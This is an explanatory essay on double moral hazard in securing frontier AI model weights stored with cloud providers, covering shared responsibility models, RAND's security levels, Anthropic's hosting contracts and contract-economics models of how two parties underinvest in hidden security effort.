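# Double moral hazard in cloud security for frontier AI models

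## Who secures what when model weights sit in a rented cloud

Double moral hazard is a problem in contract economics that arises when a result depends on work by two parties, neither can fully see the other's work, and each bears only part of the loss if things go wrong. Securing frontier AI models, the most capable ones of their time, involves this problem. Most companies that train such models (the developers) keep them on machines that another company (the provider) owns and runs, and a thief can get in through either company's part of the system.

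A thief wants the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, they condense everything expensive about training: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds a copy can skip those expenses. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a bulk copy is easier to notice if somebody is watching the outgoing traffic.

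RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that include exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with flawless code can still lose its weights to a technician with physical access to the servers, and the cloud provider, rather than the developer, may control who gets that access.

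### The layers, and who can see them

Cloud companies publish a "shared responsibility model" that divides security work between them and their customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, draws the line in its *Shared Responsibility Model* at virtualization, the software that splits one physical machine into several rented ones. AWS runs that software and everything beneath it, down to the physical security of its buildings. The customer runs everything above it, including the operating system on the rented machine, the applications, and the firewall settings. AWS and the customer are each responsible for patching their own systems and training their own employees.

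Microsoft divides responsibility in much the same way for its Azure cloud. The customer is responsible for its data, endpoints, accounts and access management, whatever type of service it rents. If the customer builds its own AI model on rented infrastructure, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for securing that model too.

For a frontier developer the division looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who runs it | What the other firm can see | What stays hidden |
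|---|---|---|---|
| Building: guards, locks, cameras | Provider | Audit reports, perhaps a tour | Whether guards follow procedure on an ordinary night |
| Provider's staff | Provider | Written policies | Vetting results; who can reach which machines |
| Hardware and firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine) | Provider | Chip type; on some machines, a signed report of settings | Handling before delivery; speed of firmware updates |
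| Management network, over which the provider's engineers control the machines | Provider | Audit summaries | Who logs in, and from where |
| Virtualization | Provider | Documentation and published flaws | Flaws the provider fixes quietly, and how long it took |
| Identities and keys | Provider builds the tools; developer sets the rules | Provider: sign-ins and key use on its own service | Shared passwords; keys left on a laptop |
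| Developer's code | Developer | Provider: computing load and traffic volumes | Bugs; forgotten extra copies of the weights |
| Developer's staff | Developer | Provider: account names | Vetting; who falls for a phishing email |

The second column follows the providers' own pages, except that AWS and Microsoft do not list firmware, the management network or staff vetting separately. Much of the last two columns is inferred from how clouds work, though published sources support the most important cells.

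Cloud customers, including AI developers, usually cannot run any security tests on the infrastructure beneath their rented machines, according to *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Instead, they rely on assessments by outside evaluators, which the provider may choose to share. AWS likewise points customers to its compliance documentation. An audit report can establish that a patching process existed at the time of the audit, but it is very little evidence of whether the provider patched a particular rack on a given day.

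Flaws in the provider's own software are even harder to track. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that customers need not act on. Microsoft and Google both announced in 2024 that they would publish identifiers for critical flaws of this kind. But the provider uses its own judgment to score severity, so a developer could rent machines for years from a provider that fixes serious flaws slowly and see nothing unusual. The council concluded in March 2026 that the organizations building the most consequential AI systems cannot demand transparency about the infrastructure they depend on. That conclusion is about the market in general, and a very large customer may well negotiate better access in private.

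The provider also has a limited view of the developer's security practices. A cloud platform carries out customers' instructions automatically, without anyone at the provider checking whether they are wise. According to the NSA, providers are not responsible for detecting when an attacker exploits a customer's mistake. If a developer's engineer leaves a credential in a public code repository, a thief who uses it looks like the engineer to the provider. Many providers also deliberately limit their own access, promising to touch a customer's resources only in specific circumstances, often with the customer's consent. A developer guarding trade secrets would want that promise, but it also keeps the provider from checking how carefully the developer works.

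The table also assumes that the developer rents bare infrastructure. Developers can instead sell access to their models through the cloud providers' own AI services, where responsibilities are divided differently. For its services, Microsoft is responsible for the AI infrastructure and for hosting the model, while the customer is responsible for how it uses the model. This division covers only Microsoft and the customer. When an outside developer's weights run inside the service, the developer's share of the work presumably depends on a private contract.

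The risk from the provider's staff has already caused a public argument. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3, a stricter internal standard that its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as partly a protection against theft of weights. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process the weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its provider. Habryka reasoned that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get a team to the machines, so Anthropic could not be keeping its promise.

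Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections cover cloud environments like any other. A second Anthropic employee said instead that the scenario was out of scope, because "insider" could include people at a partner firm who have authorized access. Habryka estimated that this reading expanded the category from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, and guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find the weights hard to extract.

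Nobody in the exchange thought a host was likely to steal the weights. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Outsiders could not settle the argument, because Clinton would not discuss specific partnerships. Anthropic may know much more about its hosts than it can publish. Still, an Anthropic employee and a careful reader of the company's policy could not agree on whether anyone at a host counts as an insider.

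### Five levels of attacker

How much this matters depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and much of the later discussion uses them.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders |
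| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND listed the minimum measures a system would need for each level. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. A draft standard for SL5 has since appeared. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed more about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

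RAND addressed these measures to AI organizations and did not divide them between a developer and its host, so the division here is inference. At SL1, the entry for physical security is the data centers of cloud providers, which a developer gets by renting. SL2 adds many measures that a developer can take alone, such as keeping weights off laptops and requiring hardware security keys. By SL4, the list includes heavier guarding, a ban on devices near the machines, hardware that caps how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it. RAND warned that meeting this level may mean changing how data centers are set up, which a tenant cannot do. As attackers get stronger, more of the defense falls to the provider, in the part of the system the developer can see least.

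### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to describe them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers. SpaceX joined them through deals made between May and October 2026, and supplies Nvidia chips that it owns. A draft of the filing also named two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Atlantic Council warned that newer clouds specializing in AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers, and that buyers may put speed of access ahead of security when computing is scarce. Anthropic has not published which host holds which weights, but any host that runs a model must have a copy of its weights.

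Anthropic's cloud contracts are long and hard to leave. According to an amended version of its IPO filing, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The terms run to 2033 for Google and Microsoft and to 2036 for Amazon. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). A vague suspicion that the host patches slowly would be unlikely to qualify. The SpaceX deals, worth up to $120.5 billion, are easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

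The cloud hosts Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each can waive its cap. A host that owns shares loses some money if Claude's weights leak, which should make it somewhat more careful. But all three also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its business that help them compete. Nobody outside these firms has measured whether owning shares or competing with Anthropic has more effect on their security work.

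Anthropic is also starting a program called Anthropic Direct, under which it will lease computing for $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners will obtain the sites and power and manage the data centers day to day. For security purposes, this is still split hosting, in which one firm owns the weights and another runs the building. Forlini describes the program as Anthropic essentially standing up its own data centers, which slightly overstates Anthropic's control over them.

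OpenAI also rents, and by the end of 2025 it had signed for capacity with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers. Meta owns much of its capacity but rents some, and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, built its own large data centers for its Grok models. Google and SpaceX are therefore each both model developer and data center operator. An attacker trying to steal Gemini from a Google data center has to get past only Google, while one trying to steal Claude, which may be in the same data center, can target either Anthropic or its cloud provider.

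### Moral hazard, single and double

Suppose you rent a storage unit. The operator hires a night guard, but you cannot tell whether the guard makes the rounds. If a thief empties your unit, you bear most of the loss, while the operator loses perhaps a month's rent and a little reputation. The operator therefore has a reason to pay for fewer rounds than you would want. This is an example of moral hazard, in which one party does too little because its effort is hidden and someone else bears part of the loss.

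If you also supply the padlock and have insurance, and the operator doesn't know how many copies of your key exist, then you too have a reason to take less care than the two of you would have agreed on if you could watch each other. The moral hazard is double because both of you can be careless. After a burglary with no sign of force, it may be impossible to tell whose carelessness let the thief in.

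Rented AI infrastructure closely matches this example. The provider's patching and vetting correspond to the guard's rounds, and the developer's credentials correspond to the copied keys. The problem is worse with weights than with furniture because a stolen model can harm people who have no contract with either company, and neither company pays for most of that harm.

Economists' formal models predict that two such parties will both put in too little effort. That economics is established, but its application to AI developers and their hosts is inference, because no published paper appears to apply the models to frontier weights. It is still unclear whether the models predict a weaker defense against a state's intelligence service when a developer and a host share the security work than when a single owner does all of it, and how far contracts, audits and technical checks could close any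 gap.

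## Why two parties with hidden effort both do too little

The economics of this problem grew out of a question about why firms exist. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. It is easy to measure how much they load in a day, but not how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called joint work of this kind team production. If the men share the pay, either of them can ease off and bear only part of the resulting loss.

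Alchian and Demsetz's answer was a supervisor who watches the workers, pays them, and keeps whatever is left over, which gives the supervisor a reason to watch carefully. They thought this was roughly what a firm is. A frontier developer and its cloud provider would struggle to find such a supervisor, since neither works for the other and the developer usually can't even test the infrastructure beneath its rented machines. So it matters how well two parties can do when nobody watches and they can only reward or punish each other for the result.

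### Holmstrom's theorem with two parties

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no rule that divides exactly the whole of a team's output among its members can get all of them to work as hard as they would jointly choose. A short version of the proof for a developer and a provider follows.

Let x be the developer's effort and y the provider's, where effort means costly security work that the other firm can't fully observe. The benefit of their work is the loss it prevents, in dollars. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

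If the two firms could see everything and agree on everything, they would raise each effort until one more unit prevented exactly as much loss as it cost:

marginal benefit of x = marginal cost of x

marginal benefit of y = marginal cost of y

Economists call this pair of efforts the first best. Now hide the efforts, so that the firms can only divide the benefit. Say the developer receives a fraction s of each extra dollar of benefit and the provider a fraction t. The developer still pays the full cost of its own effort, so it stops earlier, where

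s × marginal benefit of x = marginal cost of x

and the provider stops where t × marginal benefit of y = marginal cost of y. These conditions match the first best only if s = 1 and t = 1. But if the firms divide the benefit between themselves, with nothing going to outsiders or coming from them, then s + t = 1. That restriction is called budget balance, and it makes the first best impossible. An even split leaves both firms doing too little. Giving one firm everything fixes that firm's incentives and leaves the other with no reason to work at all.

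In the teaching notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) calls this argument a "fake proof". It works only for rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and a team might prefer a rule with a jump, such as one that moves a large sum from one member to the other when output falls a cent below target.

The full proof also covers those rules. Suppose a rule kept both firms at the first best, and the developer then reduced its effort until the benefit fell by $1. At the first best, the last bit of effort costs as much as it yields, so the developer would save almost $1. To deter this, the rule must cut the developer's payout by about $1 or more whenever the benefit falls by $1. It must also cut the provider's payout by about $1, because the provider could have caused the same fall and saved about the same amount, and nobody can tell which firm did it. Payouts would then have to fall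 by about $2 in total, but budget balance only lets them fall by $1.

### Warranties and franchises

Holmstrom wrote about colleagues who divide what they produce, while *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) applies the problem to a seller and a buyer. How well a product performs depends on the quality the seller builds into it and on how carefully the buyer uses it, and neither can easily observe what the other does. A complete warranty would give the seller a strong reason to build well but leave the buyer no reason to be careful. Without a warranty, the buyer would be careful, but the seller might not build well. Cooper and Ross used this to explain why real warranties cover only part of the loss.

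*Anti-Insurance* (Cooter and Porat, 2001) gives an example in which a seller promises something worth 100 and delivers it 70% of the time, or 90% of the time if the buyer spends 5 on helping. Helping cuts the expected loss from 30 to 10, so it is worth the 5. But a buyer who will collect 100 in damages after any failure gets 100 whether or not they help, so they have no financial reason to spend the 5. A provider that promised to compensate a developer fully for stolen weights would create the same problem, because the developer would lose its financial reason to protect its own credentials.

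The model closest to a long-running cloud contract comes from franchising. A franchisor maintains a brand and a franchisee runs a shop under it, and sales depend on the efforts of both. The franchisor could sell the franchisee the shop's whole future profit for a fixed fee. The franchisee would then work hard, but the franchisor would gain nothing from maintaining the brand. *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts* (Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, 1995) showed that a simple percentage of sales can work as well here as any more complicated formula.

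Chaudey and Fadairo (2009), in *Double-Sided Externalities and Vertical Contracting*, restate the model in a form that is easy to apply elsewhere. Sales depend on both parties' efforts and on luck, and a contract can refer only to sales. Each party must then hold a share strictly between zero and one, and that share should be larger the more the party's effort matters. The up-front fee does not affect either party's effort, only how the two divide the gains from the deal.

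The same reasoning should apply to cloud rent. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total hundreds of billions of dollars, but they give those hosts a reason to guard the weights only to the extent that a theft would put them at risk. A host that collects the same rent whether or not the weights leak needs another incentive, such as its reputation, its shares in Anthropic or a damages clause.

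Some evidence suggests that real contracts follow this logic, though it comes from franchised shops. Chaudey and Fadairo sorted 1,869 franchise chains in Germany, France and Spain into two groups. In one, the franchisor took an average of 5.6% of sales in royalties and advertising charges and owned about 7% of the outlets. In the other, it took 0.4% and owned about 13%. That fits the theory, since a franchisor that owns outlets already has a stake in the brand and needs less in royalties. The up-front fees fit less well, because most models predict lower fees where royalties are high, but fees averaged about €14,200 in the high-royalty group and €10,450 in the other. Chaudey and Fadairo also used these same variables to form the groups, so the comparison describes the chains more than it tests the theory.

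### A worked example

Made-up numbers make the size of the problem easier to see. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost the developer and the provider 100 between them. This is their joint private loss, and the unit could be millions of dollars. With no security work the chance of a theft is 90%, and each unit of effort by either firm takes off ten percentage points:

breach probability = 0.9 − 0.1x − 0.1y

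The developer's effort costs 1.25x² and the provider's costs 1.25y². One unit costs 1.25, two cost 5, and four cost 20.

Each unit of effort cuts the expected loss by 0.1 × 100 = 10. At effort x, a little more effort costs 2.5x per unit. A single decision-maker who controls both efforts and bears the whole loss therefore raises x until 2.5x = 10, at x = 4, and likewise chooses y = 4. The breach probability falls to 10%, and the total expected cost is 10 in losses plus 20 for each firm's effort, or 50.

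Suppose instead that the firms are separate, their efforts are hidden, and each bears half the loss. A unit of the developer's effort still prevents 10 of expected loss, but the developer would bear only 5 of that. The developer therefore stops where its marginal cost, 2.5x, equals 5, at x = 2. The provider likewise stops at y = 2, and the breach probability is 50%. Together the firms spend 30 less on security than before, but their expected loss from theft is 40 higher, so their total cost rises to 60.

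If the developer bears everything, it goes back to 4 and the provider does nothing. The breach probability is still 50%, and the total cost is 70.

| Who bears the loss | Developer's effort | Provider's effort | Breach probability | Cost of effort | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision-maker | 4 | 4 | 10% | 40 | 50 |
| Half each | 2 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 60 |
| Developer 80%, provider 20% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 13.6 | 63.6 |
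| Developer 100% | 4 | 0 | 50% | 20 | 70 |

The breach probability is the same however the two firms split the loss. If s is the developer's loss share, meaning the fraction of the joint private loss it bears after all payments, then the developer chooses 4s units of effort and the provider chooses 4(1 − s). Total effort is always 4, half of what the single decision-maker would choose. A more even split only reduces the cost of that effort. If the developer bears the whole loss, it supplies all four units at a cost of 20, whereas under an even split each firm supplies two units, at a combined cost of 10.

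This result depends on the two firms' efforts adding together, which often isn't true of real defenses, and on effort costing both firms the same.

A more complex payment formula wouldn't help the firms here, because a breach either happens or it doesn't, so a contract based on the result can only set one payment for each case. A firm's effort depends on the difference between its payoffs in the two cases, which is its loss share times 100.

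### Which firm should bear more

Suppose instead that effort costs the developer k_D x²/2 and the provider k_P y²/2, so that a smaller k means cheaper security work. (In the example both are 2.5.) Let m be the expected loss that one unit of either effort prevents, which is 10 in the example. The first best is x = m/k_D and y = m/k_P. With a loss share of s, the developer chooses x = sm/k_D and the provider chooses y = (1 − s)m/k_P. Compared with the first best, the firms' total cost is higher by

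(1 − s)² m²/(2k_D) + s² m²/(2k_P)

The first term is the waste from the developer's missing effort, and it shrinks as s rises. The second is the waste from the provider's, and it grows. The total is smallest where a small change in s moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

(1 − s)/k_D = s/k_P, which gives s = k_P/(k_D + k_P)

The firm with lower security costs should bear more of the loss. If their costs are equal, the formula assigns each firm half. If the provider's work is half as expensive as the developer's (k_P = 2.5 and k_D = 5), the developer should bear a third of the loss and the provider two thirds.

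In that case the first best would cost 60. The one-third share costs 66.7 and an even split costs 67.5, so moving from an even split to the ideal share removes only about a ninth of the waste. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine likewise found that tailoring a share contract to its circumstances can bring little benefit, and sometimes none. But a badly chosen share can waste much more. If the developer bears the whole loss, the total cost is 80 and the breach probability is 70%.

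The textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a simpler rule that lawyers use for accidents, the least-cost avoider principle. Under this rule, a pedestrian who could have prevented an accident more cheaply than the driver should bear the loss. Here, the rule would put all of the loss on the provider, as the cheaper firm, at a total cost of 70. That is worse for the two firms than splitting the loss, because the provider's fourth unit of effort costs far more than the developer's first. But the breach probability would be 50%, compared with 57% under the split the firms would prefer. With these numbers, someone who cared only about preventing the theft would choose the lawyers' rule over the economists' formula.

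### The outsider who breaks the budget

Holmstrom got around the theorem by dropping budget balance. In the version that Rasmusen teaches, each member receives an agreed payment if output reaches the efficient level. If it falls short by any amount, the members receive nothing and an outsider keeps the output. Anyone who slacks even a little loses the whole payment, so nobody slacks. The outsider is needed because a team that had made 99 instead of 100 would rather share the 99 than throw it away. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for a firm's owner, who would only have to be ready to collect the output if the team fell short, and wouldn't have to watch anybody as Alchian and Demsetz's supervisor did.

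That version works only if output shows for certain that somebody slacked. Rasmusen points out that free riding comes back once luck also affects the result. Luck always affects whether model weights are stolen. In the example, the thief gets in one time in ten even when both parties put in the first-best level of effort.

Cooter and Porat's proposal works even when luck affects the outcome. Each party would bear the entire loss, and the extra money would go to an outsider. Suppose the developer initially bears the whole loss of 100, and the provider promises to pay the outsider 100 after a theft. Each firm then stands to lose 100, so each picks an effort of 4 and the breach probability drops to 10%. The outsider collects 10 on average, so it can pay the firms 10 in advance for that right. The firms' total cost returns to 50, the same as if one decision-maker ran everything. Cooter and Porat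 called this anti-insurance, because it concentrates a risk that insurance would spread.

But the outsider now profits from theft. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argued in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that this could make the arrangement unbelievable, since the outsider could bribe a member of the team to slack. In the example, if the provider drops its effort from 4 to 0, the breach probability rises from 10% to 50% and the outsider expects to collect 40 more. The provider saves 20 in effort but expects to pay 40 more, which leaves it 20 worse off. Any bribe between 20 and 40 therefore leaves both of them ahead, while the developer bears 40 of extra expected loss without knowing why.

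Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as the reason that firms often pay for supervision even when a budget breaker would in theory be cheaper. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied with a payment scheme for the outsider that removes the incentive to cheat, though other economists continued to defend the objection. The objection seems stronger for frontier weights than it was for factories, because few developers would want any company to earn a large sum when their model is stolen. A government fine would also take money away from the pair, and a treasury is unlikely to offer bribes.

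The two firms could also cheat the outsider. If they keep a theft quiet, the provider saves 100 and can share the saving with the developer. Cooter and Porat discuss this problem at length because their outsider may depend on the victim to report the harm. They note that paying the victim to stay quiet would be illegal, and they suggest large penalties for failing to report. They also expect anti-insurance to work best for familiar products that sell in large numbers under stable conditions, such as used cars. Frontier model hosting is very different, with only a handful of customers and contracts that change every few months.

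### What the example assumes

Both firms in the example are risk neutral, so each treats a 10% chance of losing 100 exactly like a certain loss of 10. Holmstrom's theorem also needs this assumption. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that people who dislike risk can sometimes reach the first best with a balanced budget. They agree that if output falls short, a lottery will pick one member to forfeit everything it can be made to pay, and the others will collect the money. If the members fear the lottery enough, they will all work to avoid it. But this requires large penalties or a strong dislike of risk, and Rasmusen assumed that luck plays no part in output. A developer and a provider who tried this would sometimes have to hold the lottery after a theft that neither could reasonably have prevented.

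The firms also meet only once. Rayo (2017), in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, names repeated dealing as the standard remedy besides the outsider. Partners who expect to keep working together can promise bonuses and have good reason to pay them. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, found that even a two-period warranty can reach the first best under some conditions. Repetition also averages out luck. In an example from Rasmusen's textbook, results give an accurate estimate of effort after fifty rounds with independent luck.

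Anthropic's contracts with its three largest clouds run into the 2030s, so each firm has plenty of time to learn from repeated dealing how careful the other is. But a developer can't wait for repeated thefts to judge its provider, because stolen weights can't be recovered. Late patches, outages and lost credentials happen more often and could serve as evidence instead, if each firm tells the other about them.

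The two firms in the example also cannot check each other's effort, so their contract can depend only on whether a theft occurs. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper on Holmstrom's problem, works out how much more they would need to observe. Some contract will almost always achieve the first best with a balanced budget, even with caps on what each party can be made to pay, if the outcome has more measurable dimensions than the total number of separate kinds of effort divided by one less than the number of parties. Two firms with one kind of effort each would therefore need at least three measurements, and they have only one. They would need at least nine if the eight layers of a cloud system, from the building to the developer's staff, each counted as a separate kind of effort.

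The example also assumes that every theft is discovered. If some are not, the developer bears more than half the loss even when the contract divides it equally. Suppose the developer suffers the whole loss from a theft and the provider has promised to pay it 50 afterward. If only half of all thefts are discovered, the provider expects to pay 25 per theft and cuts its effort from 2 to 1. The developer now bears 75 per theft on average and raises its effort from 2 to 3. The breach probability stays at 50%, but the total cost rises from 60 to 62.5. To restore the even split, the provider would have to promise 100 for each discovered theft.

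Finally, the example leaves out the external loss, which is the harm to anyone except the two firms. With frontier weights, this could be much larger than the firms' own loss. The straight-line formula works only when the external loss is small. If a theft cost the public 12.5 on top of the firms' 100, the best efforts for society as a whole would be 4.5 each, and the formula would already put the breach probability at zero. The firms' own first best would stay at 4 and 4, which leaves a 10% risk of a breach. That risk is too high for the public even when the developer and provider coordinate perfectly, and hidden effort raises it to 50%.

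## How the two parties' defenses combine

Real defenses rarely work like the straight-line formula, in which a unit of the developer's effort always takes ten percentage points off the chance of a theft, however careful the provider is. The developer's strict login rules, for example, do little good if a thief can bribe a technician at the data center. How far the two firms fall short, and which of them should bear the loss, depend on how their defenses combine.

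### Three ways to combine two layers

Let p be the probability that the developer's layer holds against an attack, and q the probability that the provider's layer does. Assume the layers fail independently.

If the thief attacks one layer at random, the weights stay safe with probability (p + q)/2. A given improvement to one layer then raises that probability by the same amount however strong the other layer is, so the two parties' efforts add up. When both firms' security teams search the same access logs for an intruder, their efforts combine in roughly this way, because an hour of searching by either team helps about equally.

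If breaking either layer is enough, the weights are safe only when both hold:

breach probability = 1 − pq

A thief can steal unencrypted weights from a rented machine by using an engineer's stolen login or a flaw in the provider's virtualization software, so the weights are safe only if both the developer's and the provider's defenses hold. If these hold independently with probabilities p and q, the weights are safe with probability pq. Raising p by one percentage point then makes the weights q percentage points more likely to be safe, so the developer's work is worth more when the provider's defenses are better. Economists call such efforts complements.

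If the thief has to break both layers, then

breach probability = (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the provider stores encrypted weights and only the developer holds the keys. A thief must then both copy the provider's files and steal the developer's keys. In this case, raising p by one point removes only 1 − q points of risk. The two parties' efforts are substitutes, because a stronger defense at the provider reduces the benefit of the developer's work.

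In the encryption example, a thief does not always have to break both layers. If one stolen login can fetch both the files and the key, breaking the developer's layer is enough. If the developer keeps its keys in the provider's own key service, breaking the provider's layer may be enough. A machine also has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Unless that machine uses confidential computing, a thief who controls it may be able to read them, so one break-in can be enough while the model is serving customers, even if stealing the same weights from disk would take two.

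Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 50% chance of holding, either firm can raise its own layer's chance to 90% at a cost of 12, and a theft would cost the two firms 100 in total.

| How the layers combine | First upgrade cuts expected loss by | Second upgrade cuts it by | Cheapest plan | Result if each firm bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 20 | 20 | Both upgrade; total cost 34 | Neither upgrades; total cost 50 |
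| Breaking either layer is enough | 20 | 36 | Both upgrade; total cost 43 | Both upgrade (43) or neither does (75) |
| Thief must break both | 20 | 4 | One upgrades; total cost 17 | Neither upgrades; total cost 25 |

When the two firms' efforts are additive, an upgrade that costs 12 is worth only 10 to a firm that bears half the loss, so neither firm upgrades. No other split gets both to upgrade, because each would have to bear at least 60% of the loss.

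When an attacker needs to break only one layer, an upgrade is worth 18 to a firm if its partner has upgraded but only 10 otherwise, so each firm will upgrade if it expects the other to. A 65/35 split removes this uncertainty. An upgrade is worth 13 to the firm with 65% even if it upgrades alone, so it upgrades. The other firm then follows because its own upgrade is worth 12.6.

When the thief must break both layers, only one upgrade is worth buying. Neither firm buys it if they split the loss evenly, but a firm that bears more than 60% of the loss will.

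A second layer can even make the weights less safe. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free riding can have this effect on systems with backups. Suppose the developer's layer is the only one, and the developer bears half the loss from a breach. Upgrading is worth 20 to the developer, which is more than it costs, so the developer upgrades and the breach probability is 10%. Now add a provider's layer that the thief must also break. The developer's upgrade is then worth only 10, which is less than it costs. Neither firm upgrades, and the breach probability rises to 25%.

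### Who free-rides

Economists had usually assumed that when people contribute voluntarily to something they all share, the total is the sum of their contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, which tends to happen where each person can veto the total. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it. The formula 1 − pq is a softer version of the weakest link, and the formula for a thief who must break both layers is a softer version of the best shot.

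In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied these rules to computer systems that several people keep running. He assumed that each unit of effort costs a given person the same, whereas in the earlier example each extra unit cost more than the last. This makes free riding more extreme. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the most at stake per dollar of cost does all the work.

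When efforts add up, the party with more at stake per dollar of effort does all the work, and it may be the wrong party. Suppose a theft would cost the developer 80 and the provider 20, and a unit of effort costs the developer 2 and the provider 1. The developer has 40 at stake per dollar and the provider 20, so the developer does everything, although the provider could do the same work at half the cost. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, analyzed the case where many users have equal stakes but different costs. The user with the lowest cost does all the work, as it should, but does too little of it. Varian's best-shot case has the same outcome as the case where efforts add up.

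With a weakest link, neither firm gains by free riding, because the other firm's work is useless alone. Each firm matches its partner up to the level it would choose for itself, so the firm with less at stake per dollar sets the limit. If the firms are identical, that limit is the efficient level. But any lower level, including zero, is also stable, because neither firm has a reason to do more than it expects its partner to do. Even if the firms cooperate perfectly, improving a weakest link is expensive because both must pay for every step.

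Varian found that when security depends on the weakest link, it helps if one firm moves first and the other can see what it did. Only the best of the stable outcomes then survives, because the first firm knows its partner will match it. When efforts add up, taking turns never helps and sometimes hurts, because the first firm can do nothing and leave the work to its partner. A provider that announces which tasks it will leave to customers may be doing something similar, or it may just be telling them what they need to know.

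*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports laboratory tests of these predictions. Participants' behavior strongly supported the theory under all three rules when they took turns, but they got only part of the way to the ideal result when they chose at the same time. A developer and its host are closer to the second case because they mostly can't see each other's work.

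### An attacker who picks the easier layer

The attacker's behavior also affects which formula applies. Suppose breaking either layer is enough, and the developer's layer has a 90% chance of holding and the provider's 50%. The table shows the chance that the weights stay safe, and how it changes if either firm improves its layer by nine percentage points.

| What the thief does | Safety now | Developer's layer raised to 99% | Provider's layer raised to 59% |
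|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks one layer at random | 70% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Attacks both layers | 45% | 49.5% | 53.1% |
| Attacks only the weaker layer | 50% | 50% | 59% |

A thief who finds the weaker layer and attacks only that one turns the formula into

safety = the smaller of p and q

which is the weakest-link rule. The developer's improvement is then worth nothing. The thief who attacks both layers does more damage in this example, but needs two operations and gives the defenders two chances to notice.

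An attacker can deliberately target the easier layer only if they know which one it is. The amateurs at RAND's first security level, who try targets at random, mostly don't know. An intelligence service that can study both firms for a year is much more likely to find out, so the weakest-link rule probably describes the most dangerous attackers best.

The developer has a harder problem because it can see little of the provider's layer. It may keep improving its own layer when that is already the stronger one, or neglect it because it wrongly suspects the provider's is weaker.

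### When neither firm can succeed alone

Strict complements are efforts that achieve nothing unless both parties make them. In *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, Legros and Matthews (1992) found the exact condition under which partners can divide everything they produce between themselves and still reach the first best. Partnerships with strict complements meet this condition, which makes them an exception to Holmstrom's theorem.

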